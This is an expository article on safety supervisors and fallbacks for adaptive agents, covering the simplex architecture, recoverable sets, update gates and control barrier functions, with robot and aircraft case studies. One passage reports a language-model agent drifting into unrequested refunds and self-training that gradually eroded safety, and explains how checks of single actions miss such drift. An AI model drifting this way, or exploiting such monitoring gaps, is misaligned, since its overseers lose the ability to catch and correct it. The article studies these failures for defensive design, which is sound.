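# When a safety supervisor should override an adaptive agent

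## The agent, the fallback and the supervisor

An adaptive agent is a machine or program that changes its own behaviour to do better at its task. Where such an agent could hurt someone, engineers often pair it with a supervisor, a simpler layer that can overrule the agent and switch to a fallback, which is a fixed behaviour the engineers understand better. Several fields have invented this arrangement independently, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists sandboxing, emergency braking, active safety and safety filtering among the names for it.

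F-16 fighters use one version of this layout, with the pilot as the agent. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same layout for cars and drones that run on learned software. A monitor supervises a high-performance learned controller, and a verified safe controller can take over. This is the simplex architecture, which the next section explains.

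*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) includes a Starship delivery robot among its pictures of autonomous robots already in use. A similar robot that learns to drive faster can illustrate the basic terms. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position, speed and heading, and whatever its sensors detect about kerbs and people. It then takes an *action*, such as a command to the motors and steering. Machine-learning researchers call the rule that turns states into actions a *policy*. Control engineers call it a *controller*, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard et al., 2026) uses the two words for the same thing.

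A *reward* is a number that scores how things are going, such as one point per parcel delivered minus a small penalty for every second on the road. A *learning update* is a change to the policy, based on experience, that is meant to raise the total reward over the long run. For example, after a month of deliveries, an update might change the policy to brake later at crossings because this saves nine seconds a trip. An *adaptive policy* is one that keeps changing in this way.

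That reward does not penalise the robot for bruising someone's ankle. The designers could add a penalty for collisions, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that such penalties are hard to weight properly and don't guarantee safe behaviour once the robot is in service. This is why the robot has a separate safety layer.

### One action, or every later action

The *supervisor* is the layer that decides whether to use the adaptive policy or the better-understood behaviour. It can decide this at two quite different points.

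The supervisor can *override* an action by replacing or altering what the adaptive policy has just proposed. For example, if a robot's policy commands full speed, the supervisor can send a braking command to the motors instead. A second later, the policy may be back in control, unchanged.

The supervisor can also refuse a change to the policy itself. An *update gate* is the test that decides whether a changed policy, the *candidate*, replaces the policy now in force, the *incumbent*. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates this decision from the decision to block an action. In that paper, a supervisor on board the spacecraft can reject or interrupt actions as they come. Changes to the robot's learned weights or skills alter its future behaviour, so they go through a separate evaluation before release, with regression tests to check that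 what used to work still works.

Neither power can replace the other. Refusing an update does not stop motion already under way, so a robot rolling towards a child keeps rolling if the supervisor only switches off its learning. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) notes that setting the parameter update to zero prevents further change to the parameters but does not by itself keep a robot or vehicle safe.

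A gate is useful even when the supervisor can veto any dangerous action, partly because some harm can't be detected by looking at one action at a time. Suppose a hundred delivery robots each make ten decisions a second for eight hours a day, or about ten billion decisions a year in total. If an update raises the chance of an injury from one in ten billion decisions to one in a billion, every individual decision still looks harmless, but the town goes from about one injury a year to about ten.

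Another reason is that the harm may lie in a pattern of actions rather than in any one of them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent, running on a language model, that keeps a memory of past cases. The memory links refunds with good feedback, and the agent starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one. Any single refund is ordinary customer service, so a supervisor that checks refunds one at a time has no obvious point at which to object. Someone comparing the agent's policy before and after the change would see the problem at once.

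The change can also be slow. In a separate experiment, Shao and colleagues trained two language models for 200 steps on tasks the models had generated themselves, and measured every ten steps how safely each responded to harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over the run. A gate that compares each candidate only with the version just before it could pass every small loss, even as those losses added up to a large one.

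### Allowed is not the same as recoverable

To override an action in time, a supervisor needs to distinguish a state that is already bad from one that will become bad whatever anyone does. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it will in about 14 milliseconds. Stopping within two feet would take a deceleration of around 167 times gravity. A road car on dry tarmac manages roughly one times gravity, and needs more than 300 feet to stop from that speed.

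The *allowed set* is the set of states that break no safety rule at this moment. The *recoverable set* is the set of allowed states from which the fallback, the controller that takes over when the supervisor steps in, can keep the system allowed for ever. The car is inside the allowed set and outside the recoverable set. (The literature usually has "constraint set" and "safe set" for these.)

For the car the boundary is a line of school physics. If the fallback brakes at a steady rate a, a car moving at speed v stops after a distance of v²/2a. A car at distance d from the wall is therefore recoverable exactly when

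d ≥ v²/2a.

More generally, write A for the allowed set, and x(t) for the state that the system reaches after starting at x and spending a time t under the fallback. The recoverable set is then

R = {x : x(t) is in A for every t ≥ 0}.

Because this definition includes the fallback, changing the fallback can change which states are recoverable. Halving a car's braking force, for example, doubles its stopping distance, so it can no longer stop before the wall from some states that used to be recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is a property of the system together with its controller and can't be defined without one. The largest set of states that any controller could keep safe is called the viability kernel, and a particular fallback will often protect only part of it.

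Learning also reduces the margin. A delivery robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second. If an update teaches it to travel at 3 metres per second, it needs 2.25 metres, so it can no longer stop in time when a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead.

So a supervisor that waits until a rule is broken acts too late. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, call this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. If a fast car is approaching stopped traffic, accelerating causes no immediate collision but may leave the car unable to avoid one moments later. They apply the same idea to conversation. A chatbot breaks no rule by telling a child to fetch a bowl, but the child may then put a metal bowl in the microwave.

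The supervisor should act while the state is still recoverable. Suppose the system starts inside the recoverable set, and the supervisor hands control to the fallback whenever the proposed action would lead out of it. The system then never leaves the set, because the supervisor permits only actions that end in a recoverable state, and the fallback's actions keep the system in the set by definition. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives this guarantee only for systems that begin inside the set the fallback can keep safe. A supervisor switched on two feet from the wall is too late, because the system is already outside that set. The guarantee also holds only as far as the model used for the check matches the real machine.

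### What the adaptive policy is held against

A *reference behaviour* is the fixed, better-understood behaviour that a supervisor compares the adaptive policy with. The term covers three things that serve different purposes.

When the supervisor overrides the agent, a *fallback* takes over. The delivery robot's fallback might brake to a halt and wait. The F-16's fallback rolls the aircraft to wings level, then pulls up at five times gravity. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which deal with the emergency and hand control back as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which complete the task in a simpler way. A robot that drives home at walking pace on its factory settings has a reversionary fallback.

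A *reference model* is a fixed description of how the controlled system should respond, and does not itself control anything. For example, when told to go at 1.5 metres per second, the robot should reach that speed within two seconds without overshooting. The adaptive controller measures the gap between the actual state and the state the model predicts, and adjusts its own settings to shrink the gap. Vernade and colleagues describe this method, model reference adaptive control, as a way to keep the response steady when the machine itself changes, as the robot does when someone loads it with bottled water. However, the controller may be unable to match the model. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook that credits the scheme to Whitaker, warns that a controller can reproduce the reference model only under restrictive conditions.

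An *incumbent* is a complete working policy that the candidate is meant to outperform. Its advantage is a track record, which the candidate does not yet have. A policy can be the incumbent without proof that it is safe in any absolute sense, so "no worse than the incumbent" is a weaker guarantee than "never leaves the recoverable set".

One policy can fill two of these roles. Last month's driving policy, for example, might serve as both incumbent and fallback. This is risky because a policy that delivers parcels well on ordinary days may be useless when a pedestrian is a metre ahead. The brake-and-wait fallback would also make a poor incumbent, because it delivers nothing and almost any candidate would beat it.

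### Two ways to be wrong

*Over-intervention* is overriding an action, or refusing an update, that would have done no harm. *Under-intervention* is letting through an action or update that does harm the supervisor could have prevented. For the delivery robot they look like this:

| Decision | Over-intervention | Under-intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Override one action | The robot brakes hard for a drifting carrier bag | The robot keeps its speed and hits a cyclist it had room to avoid |
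| Refuse an update | The gate rejects a faster route that was just as safe | The gate accepts later braking, and injuries rise over the following months |

The words "could have prevented" exclude cases where no override would have helped. If a branch falls on a robot parked at the kerb, for example, the supervisor has made no error.

Whether it is worse to intervene needlessly or to miss a real danger depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with Auto GCAS. Lift doors should reopen at the least suspicion of a person in the way, since people can take the stairs if the doors keep reopening. The designers of Auto GCAS, however, had to keep false alarms very low. One pilot told researchers that a single needless fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Needless interventions can therefore leave the supervisor unable to act when it is needed. A later section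 assigns a penalty to each error.

A supervisor that always overrides the agent avoids under-intervention, but it runs the fallback all the time, so it is safe only if the fallback is. Braking to a halt, for example, is dangerous if the robot stops on a tram line. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) addresses the danger that a naively executed fallback adds hazards of its own. It requires a set of states in which the system can stay safely under a recovery policy (for example, an aircraft on the ground, at zero altitude and zero speed, with no control input), and it restricts normal operation so that the fallback always remains feasible. A gate that refuses every update has a similar weakness, because it keeps the incumbent, faults included, while the streets around it change.

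Among supervisors that keep the system safe, the better one intervenes less. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. A design with a larger set intervenes less often and still guarantees safety.

### Why have a supervisor at all

The basic argument for a supervisor is that it can be simpler than the agent, so people can check it. The delivery robot's supervisor has to establish whether the robot can still stop, but it doesn't have to work out how to get a parcel across town by noon. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the supervisor does not get harder as the agent grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the agent changes. For an adaptive policy, the second advantage is larger, because a proof about the policy may not hold after it changes. *A Decade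 of Learning-Based Control* (2026) likewise describes safety filters, supervisors that alter a proposed action only as far as safety requires, as independent of the control policy.

However, a supervisor adds cost and complexity, and it gives the system more parts that can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one where a simple controller would meet the requirements. They also say that a supervisor is no substitute for some confidence in the agent itself.

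The basic objection to letting the supervisor override the agent is that the supervisor may have less information. It can be checked because its model of the world is small, but a small model leaves things out. After a thousand trips, the adaptive policy may account for cyclists who always swing wide on one street, or wet leaves that lengthen the stopping distance on one corner. A supervisor that lacks this information brakes unnecessarily for the cyclists and lets the robot take the corner too fast.

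Designers can guard against the second kind of ignorance by assuming the worst, but this causes more of the first kind of error. Bajcsy and Fisac observe that without good models of how people behave, the safest assumptions have traditionally been rigidly pessimistic, which often makes the automation overcautious even in ordinary encounters. Limits on computation add to this caution. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the safe sets that engineers can calculate in advance for complicated systems may be far smaller than the true ones. When they are, the supervisor overrides the agent in states that were recoverable.

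How serious this objection is depends on what can go wrong. A fairly simple model of terrain and flight is enough to determine when an F-16 must pull up, because the ground does not react to the aircraft. A robot moving among pedestrians needs a supervisor that models how they react to it as well as how its brakes work. For the agent that hands out refunds, it is hard even to define the state, let alone determine which states are recoverable.

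## Choosing a fallback and deciding when it must take over

The simplex architecture splits a control system into three parts. The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has shown that it is safe. In an adaptive agent, this is the adaptive policy. The *baseline controller* is the fallback, which engineers have verified. The *decision module* is the supervisor.

These parts run in a loop, perhaps twenty times a second. Sensors measure the state, and the advanced controller proposes a command. The decision module then works out where that command could take the machine before the next measurement, and whether the baseline controller could still keep it safe from there. If so, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over until the decision module hands control back. A later section covers the problems with handing control back. *An Empirical Analysis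 of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car with duplicate controls, where the student may drive for as long as the instructor can still step in.

### Using a complex part without trusting it

Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, summarises the 2001 article of the same name in which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave the general argument for simplex. Sha assumes that complex software has more bugs, that extra effort removes them at a diminishing rate, and that budgets are finite. A formula that fits these assumptions gives the chance that a program runs for a time t without failing:

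R = e^(−kCt/E).

Here C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that went into it, and k is a constant. If kt = 1, C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works about 90% of the time. Three teams could instead write separate versions and use the majority result, which is a common way to improve reliability. If they share the same total effort, each version works only 74% of the time and the majority is right 83% of the time, less often than the single program.

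Suppose a project splits its effort between a main program and a backup, and adds a test that catches every failure of the main program. The system works 96.7% of the time if the two programs are equally complex, and 99.6% if the backup is a tenth as complex. The simpler backup therefore cuts failures by a factor of about nine. These figures overstate the benefit because they assume independent failures and a perfect test, and Sha acknowledged that neither is easy to achieve in practice.

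*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later position paper by Sha, illustrates the argument with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have verified bubble sort, which is slow, but can't verify a much faster program. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the items, so that it can't add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while bubble sort might need half a trillion. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always right even though the fast program is unverified.

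Control is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's supervisor instead checks whether the simple controller could cope with the state that follows. A delivery robot that drives round the block twice for no reason passes this check, because it wastes time but stays recoverable. The Boeing 777 works on a similar principle. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the older one can stabilise.

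Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace Simplex to the tasks of trying out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it runs. Foo describes a demonstration by Sha's group called Telelab, which used a real inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor has to keep balanced on end. Visitors could send in a control program over the web, even one with deliberate bugs, and it replaced the running one without stopping the pendulum. When a program began to let the pole fall, Telelab took back control and kept it upright. An agent that learns while it operates poses much the same problem, except that every update produces a new controller that no engineer wrote.

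### What the fallback has to guarantee

The full recoverable set is often too hard to compute, so engineers look for a smaller set of allowed states that the system, once inside, never leaves while the fallback is in control. Every state in such a set is recoverable, so the supervisor can use that set instead of the full one.

One way to prove that a set has this property is to find a function h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and then show that the fallback never lets h drop below zero. For a robot at distance d from an obstacle, moving at speed v and braking at a rate a, a suitable function is

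h = d − v²/2a,

which is the distance that would be left over after a full stop. While the robot brakes, d shrinks at the rate v. The stopping distance v²/2a also shrinks at the rate v, so h stays constant. A robot that starts to brake with h at zero or above therefore stops in time. (The next section uses functions like h to correct commands instead of replacing them.)

This proof depends on the robot braking as hard as the fallback commands, which it may not be able to do. Suppose the formula uses a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, but worn tyres provide only 4. The calculated stopping distance then shrinks at four-fifths of v while d shrinks at v, so h falls, and a robot that started at the edge of the set hits the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues therefore count a control law as usable only if the actuators can deliver what it commands.

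Damage can also invalidate a proof that was correct for the undamaged machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, give the example of a pendulum on a cart whose damaged wheels add friction. Their monitor estimates how far the machine has departed from its model. If the estimate passes a threshold, a fallback designed to tolerate such changes takes over, even when the state still looks safe. The guarantee requires a known limit on how much a failure can alter the motion, and it doesn't cover failed sensors or actuators.

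The fallback must also be able to run when the supervisor needs it. A correct braking program can't help if the adaptive policy has crashed the computer it runs on. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller always runs on time.

A delivery robot's fallback can usually be to stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a movement it can repeat indefinitely, such as circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues consider a spacecraft near another that is in a circular orbit. With the right combination of position and velocity, the first spacecraft can switch off its engines and trace an ellipse, twice as long as it is wide, around the second. If the ellipse is wide enough to maintain the minimum separation, the first spacecraft can stay on it without using fuel. In practice, the slightest push would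 move it off the ellipse, so the fallback also has to correct small errors.

Because the recoverable set depends on the fallback, a better fallback lets the supervisor wait longer before it overrides the agent. Suppose a robot heading towards an obstacle at 10 metres per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared, or swerve with the same acceleration sideways. It needs 10 metres to stop. Moving 1.5 metres to the side to clear the obstacle takes about 0.8 seconds, during which the robot covers roughly 8 metres (ignoring the time it needs to straighten up). If the next lane is clear and has room to stop in, a supervisor with both fallbacks can let the robot get about 2 metres closer to the obstacle than one that can only brake.

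Aircraft designers already use several fallbacks. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, for example, chooses from nine escape manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach in which the supervisor waits until only one manoeuvre still works, then uses it. Wang and colleagues also use several fallbacks, to enlarge the safety envelope. But engineers have to verify every manoeuvre they add.

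### The switching rule

A real supervisor makes decisions at intervals. Once it lets a command through, it can't step in until the next control period, so it has to judge the state the machine will be in by then. The switching rule is therefore to let the agent act for one more period only if the worst state that could result is still recoverable and the machine breaks no safety rule during that period.

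For a robot heading towards an obstacle, the worst case is that the agent accelerates as hard as it can for the whole period. Write c for that acceleration and T for the length of the period. The robot travels vT + cT²/2 and ends up at speed v + cT, and the fallback then has to stop it. The supervisor can therefore let the agent act only if

d ≥ vT + cT²/2 + (v + cT)²/2a.

Suppose the robot is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and has a control period of 0.1 seconds. In one period it travels at most 1.015 metres and reaches at most 10.3 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 10.609 metres, so the supervisor must take over when the obstacle is less than about 11.6 metres away. If it waited until 10 metres, the stopping distance at the original speed, it could be too late, because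 the last command it allowed might have left the robot too little room to stop.

Designers can reduce this distance by checking more often. With a period of 0.05 seconds, the threshold falls to about 10.8 metres. The supervisor can also evaluate the command the agent has proposed instead of assuming the worst one. Holding speed requires only 11 metres with the original period, so at 11.3 metres the supervisor can allow that command but would have to block hard acceleration.

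If the engineers can guarantee only 4 metres per second squared of braking, perhaps because the pavement may be wet, the threshold rises to about 14.3 metres. Overrides between 11.6 and 14.3 metres are then over-interventions on a dry day, when the brakes would have provided 5 metres per second squared, but the extra 2.7 metres may prevent a crash on a wet day. Unless the supervisor can detect whether the pavement is wet, it has to use the longer distance every time.

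### Finding the recoverable set

For a robot braking in a straight line, a little algebra gives the whole recoverable set. Most machines are more complicated, and engineers have three main ways to compute or approximate the set.

The original simplex designs used a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns each state a number V that behaves like energy and falls while the fallback is in control. The states with V below some level form a set that the system can't leave, because V would have to rise for it to get out. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback acts like a damped spring, with an acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. They use the function

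V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Under this fallback, V changes at the rate −0.2x₁² − 2x₂², so V never increases. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the allowed square, so every state in the ellipse is recoverable. The ellipse covers only about 69% of the square, and some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable.

With more variables the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, xᵀPx ≤ 1, and the engineers must choose the matrix P. If the equations of motion are linear and the safety limits are flat-sided, the conditions on P are *linear matrix inequalities*, which standard software can solve to find the largest ellipsoid that fits. Checking whether a state is inside the ellipsoid then takes very little computation. Nesti and colleagues used an ellipsoid to supervise a neural network balancing a pendulum with four state variables, and computing xᵀPx never took more than 0.4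 microseconds.

In the same experiment, Nesti and colleagues left out part of the switching rule. They note that a guarantee requires the supervisor to predict the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable set. Their supervisor checked only the current state, since computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. They never saw the pendulum escape this way. They also simulated the fallback from points on the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered the pendulum every time, though they acknowledge that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

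Engineers can also compute, before the machine runs, which states can lead to a violation. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability does this on a grid of states. It treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance, and it can find recoverable sets with awkward shapes that an ellipsoid would fit badly. But each added variable multiplies the size of the grid. At 100 grid points per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million points, and one with six needs a trillion. The engineers may also have to repeat the computation when the surroundings change, for example when someone parks a van on the robot's route.

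The remaining option is to simulate the fallback while the machine runs, starting from the predicted state and continuing for a few seconds. If the path breaks no rule and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still off the road, the predicted state is recoverable. A parked van is just another input to the simulation. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a longer simulation is more sensitive to noise, and that checking the path only at certain moments can miss a violation between them. Engineers can shorten the simulation by finding a larger safe set, so this method often involves some of the same work as the other two.

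### Real-time reachability on small racing cars

A single simulation is enough only if the supervisor has the exact state and an exact model. Otherwise it has to check every path the machine might take. Musau and colleagues did this in real time for one-tenth-scale racing cars, both simulated and physical.

The cars received commands 20 times a second. For each command, the supervisor had 25 milliseconds to compute a series of boxes that contained every position the car could reach over the next second. It began with long time steps, which gave oversized boxes, then halved the step and recomputed the boxes while time remained. If the boxes still touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car, the fallback took over. The horizon was one second because the cars could stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 metres per second.

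The supervisor assumed that the car would hold the proposed command for the whole second, and checked whether this would cause a collision. Unlike the switching rule above, it didn't check whether the fallback could save the car afterwards. Musau and colleagues accept that their cars can therefore reach a state from which every path ends in a crash.

They tested three controllers in simulation, with five one-minute runs in each setting. The first followed the centre of the track. On tracks with obstacles, it collided in 40% to 100% of runs without the supervisor, depending on the setting, and in none with it. The second was a neural network that steered from camera images. With three opponents and obstacles, at 1.5 metres per second, the supervisor reduced the share of runs with a collision from 100% to zero. With two opponents, the share fell only to 80%.

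The third controller steered towards the widest gap. In one setting, at 0.5 metres per second with two opponents, it had no collisions on its own but collided in every run under supervision. The fallback was an unverified, more cautious version of the same gap-following program. It drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped if anything came within half a metre, while the other cars drove at 0.5. It may have been in their way, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

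In later experiments, Musau and colleagues eliminated the collisions by checking further ahead, but the fallback then drove much more of the time. Computing speed was less of a problem. On the car's own computer, the check took about 10 milliseconds on average, and with the 25-millisecond budget it missed at most 0.03% of its deadlines.

The experiments also show that overrides increase quickly with uncertainty. When the supervisor knew the car's position exactly and treated its model as exact, the neural network was in control 80% of the time. Allowing for a 25% error in the model's parameters reduced this to 56%, and allowing for a 45% error reduced it to 38%. When the supervisor also had to estimate the car's position from sensor data, the network was in control less than 2% of the time at the 45% level, because the boxes had grown so large that almost any command appeared to risk a collision.

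### Replacing the verified fallback with a checked plan

Verifying a fallback for every state in advance can be the hardest part of building a simplex system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that avoids this by checking individual plans while the machine runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines under computer control.) The baseline controller in this design can be a neural network, and it can make mistakes.

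At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller adds a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety. The decision module simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if the plan is *permanently safe*, which means that the system breaks no rule while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever, under any disturbances the model allows. The system stores an accepted plan and carries out its first command. If the decision module rejects the plan or runs out of time to check it, the system carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

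For the robot with good brakes, a plan might be the agent's command for a tenth of a second, then full braking, then standing still. Suppose the robot is 12 metres from the obstacle and the agent commands it to accelerate. The plan passes, so the robot stores it and accelerates to 10.3 metres per second. It is now about 11 metres away, and the agent commands it to accelerate again. The new plan fails, so the robot follows the rest of the stored one and stops about 0.4 metres short of the obstacle.

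The system is provably safe because it starts with a permanently safe plan and replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so it always has one to follow. A poor baseline controller can't cause an accident, but it causes more overrides because the decision module rejects its plans. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the agent is never overridden if it proposes only recoverable commands, the baseline controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the decision module recognises every safe plan.

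They first tested the design on simulated robots that had to cross a circle at the same time. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

The second test used simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a large circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which its designers had tested mostly on pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and so forced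 much smaller detours. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely under Black-Box Simplex, flying in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed, with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet.

These results show that engineers don't have to verify the baseline controller, but the system still needs a trusted fallback, which here is the stored plan. To rely on that plan, engineers have to trust the decision module that checked it, the model the module used, the sensors that measured the starting state, and the plan the system had when it was switched on. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, a plan judged permanently safe can lead to a crash, and so can a verified braking controller.

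A stored plan also has the weakness that its commands are fixed, whereas a good controller measures what is happening and corrects for it. When Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty about the robots' speeds, the range of possible positions grew over the course of the plan because nothing in the plan compensated for that uncertainty. The wider the range, the harder it is to find a plan that the decision module can accept.

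The meaning of "permanently safe" also depends on what the model includes. The F-16 check accepts a plan if, at the end of it, the aircraft are flying nearly level and have been moving apart for several seconds. They will keep moving apart if they fly straight, but the check doesn't account for fuel, mountains or any aircraft that the system doesn't control.

Computation time could also be a problem. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system made a decision every two seconds. A single processor that simulated fifteen aircraft in turn could therefore simulate only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, but an aircraft takes nearly two minutes to cross the 90,000-foot circle. With a processor for each aircraft, the system could simulate about 110 seconds ahead. If it ran out of time, the system would still be safe, but the aircraft would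 keep following old plans.

### Supervising learned controllers on a rover and a delivery robot

Two case studies from 2025 used neural networks as the advanced controller. Besides the pendulum, Nesti and colleagues built a rover that drove itself along a corridor. They ran the network and the safety software on the same chip but in two isolated virtual machines, so that a crash or cyber-attack in the network's machine could not reach the fallback.

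The researchers had no good equations for everything that might go wrong in a corridor, so they used laser distance readings to define three zones around the rover. The outer two limited its speed to 1.5 and 1 metres per second. The inner one made it stop until a person allowed it to continue. They set the distances by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. The rover stopped in time when they drove it at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the supervisor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

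The side zones were less convincing. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and wide side zones would have stopped the rover constantly, so the researchers made them smaller. They justified this partly by the fact that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. This makes the supervisor's safety depend on the network, which it is supposed not to trust. In a simulated attack, the researchers doubled the network's commands, which removed that limit. The rover swerved more but finished the course, with the supervisor slowing it down several times. One successful run doesn't show that the side zones would be wide enough in general.

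In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) studied a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. A reinforcement-learning policy drove the robot, and the fallback was a simple program that steered towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. To find where this fallback was reliable, they simulated it from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. In the region where it always settled back onto the path, it never strayed more than 0.681 metres from it. They then subtracted 0.05 metres from this distance, the furthest the robot could move in one control period, so that the supervisor would switch early enough without having to predict the next state.

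They tried two versions of the policy, one fully trained and one whose training they had stopped early to make it unsafe. On a simulated track with square corners, over 30 runs each, they obtained these results:

| Controller | Furthest from path (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Fully trained policy with supervisor | 0.708 | 0.492 |
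| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 | 0.805 |
| Undertrained policy with supervisor | 0.936 | 0.500 |

The supervisor kept both policies within the 1-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But both went further from the path than the 0.681 metres that over a million simulations had predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp corners, which created worse cases than any in the random paths. The simulations had missed a situation as common as a street corner, and the robot stayed within its limit only because the limit was larger than the predicted distance.

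The table also shows that the supervisor removed almost all of the benefit of learning on this track. Without the supervisor, the trained policy was about 50% faster than the fallback, but with it, the policy was less than 1% faster. This was partly because the fallback kept control for at least 12.45 seconds each time it took over. On a gently curving track, the supervisor hardly intervened and the policy kept its full speed.

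According to Foo, Sha expected the fallback generally not to restrict the advanced controller, because a controller designed for stability can handle a wider range of states than one designed for performance. This expectation held on gentle curves but failed at corners, where the policy's speed took the robot outside the range of states that the slow fallback could handle. Jäger and colleagues suggest measuring that range more accurately and giving the robot several fallbacks to choose from according to the situation.

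## Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A robot that is going slightly too fast doesn't need an emergency stop. A safety filter looks for the action nearest to the agent's proposal that keeps the system recoverable, and applies that one. If u is the action applied and p is the proposal, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − p|², subject to u keeping the system recoverable.

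When the proposal is already safe, the nearest safe action is the proposal itself. If the agent asks for an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and anything up to 1 is safe, the robot accelerates at 1, whereas a simplex supervisor would hand control to the brakes. (Wang and colleagues use "safety filter" more broadly, for any combination of a fallback, a monitor and a rule for intervening, which includes simplex.)

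### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The filter must solve this problem many times a second, so it needs a quick test of whether an action is safe. The usual test uses a function like h in the previous section, which is zero at the edge of a recoverable set. In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is never falling at the edge. This condition doesn't limit how the system approaches the edge. Forbidding h from ever falling would be safe, but a robot 50 metres from a wall could then never move towards it.

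Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the condition that most filters now use:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Here γ is a positive number that the designer picks. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. A *control barrier function* is an h for which some available action always meets this condition. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh.)

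For the braking robot in the previous section, the margin is h = d − v²/2a. If the robot accelerates at c, the margin changes at the rate −v(1 + c/a), so the condition becomes

c ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

With a = 5 metres per second squared, γ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to obstacle (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
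|---|---|---|
| 26 | 16 | 3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

Suppose the agent keeps commanding an acceleration of 3, starting at 26 metres. The filter gradually reduces the command, the robot's speed peaks at about 10.5 metres per second, and its braking never exceeds about 3.8 metres per second squared. Under the switching rule from the previous section, the robot would reach just over 12 metres per second and then go from full acceleration to full braking in a single step.

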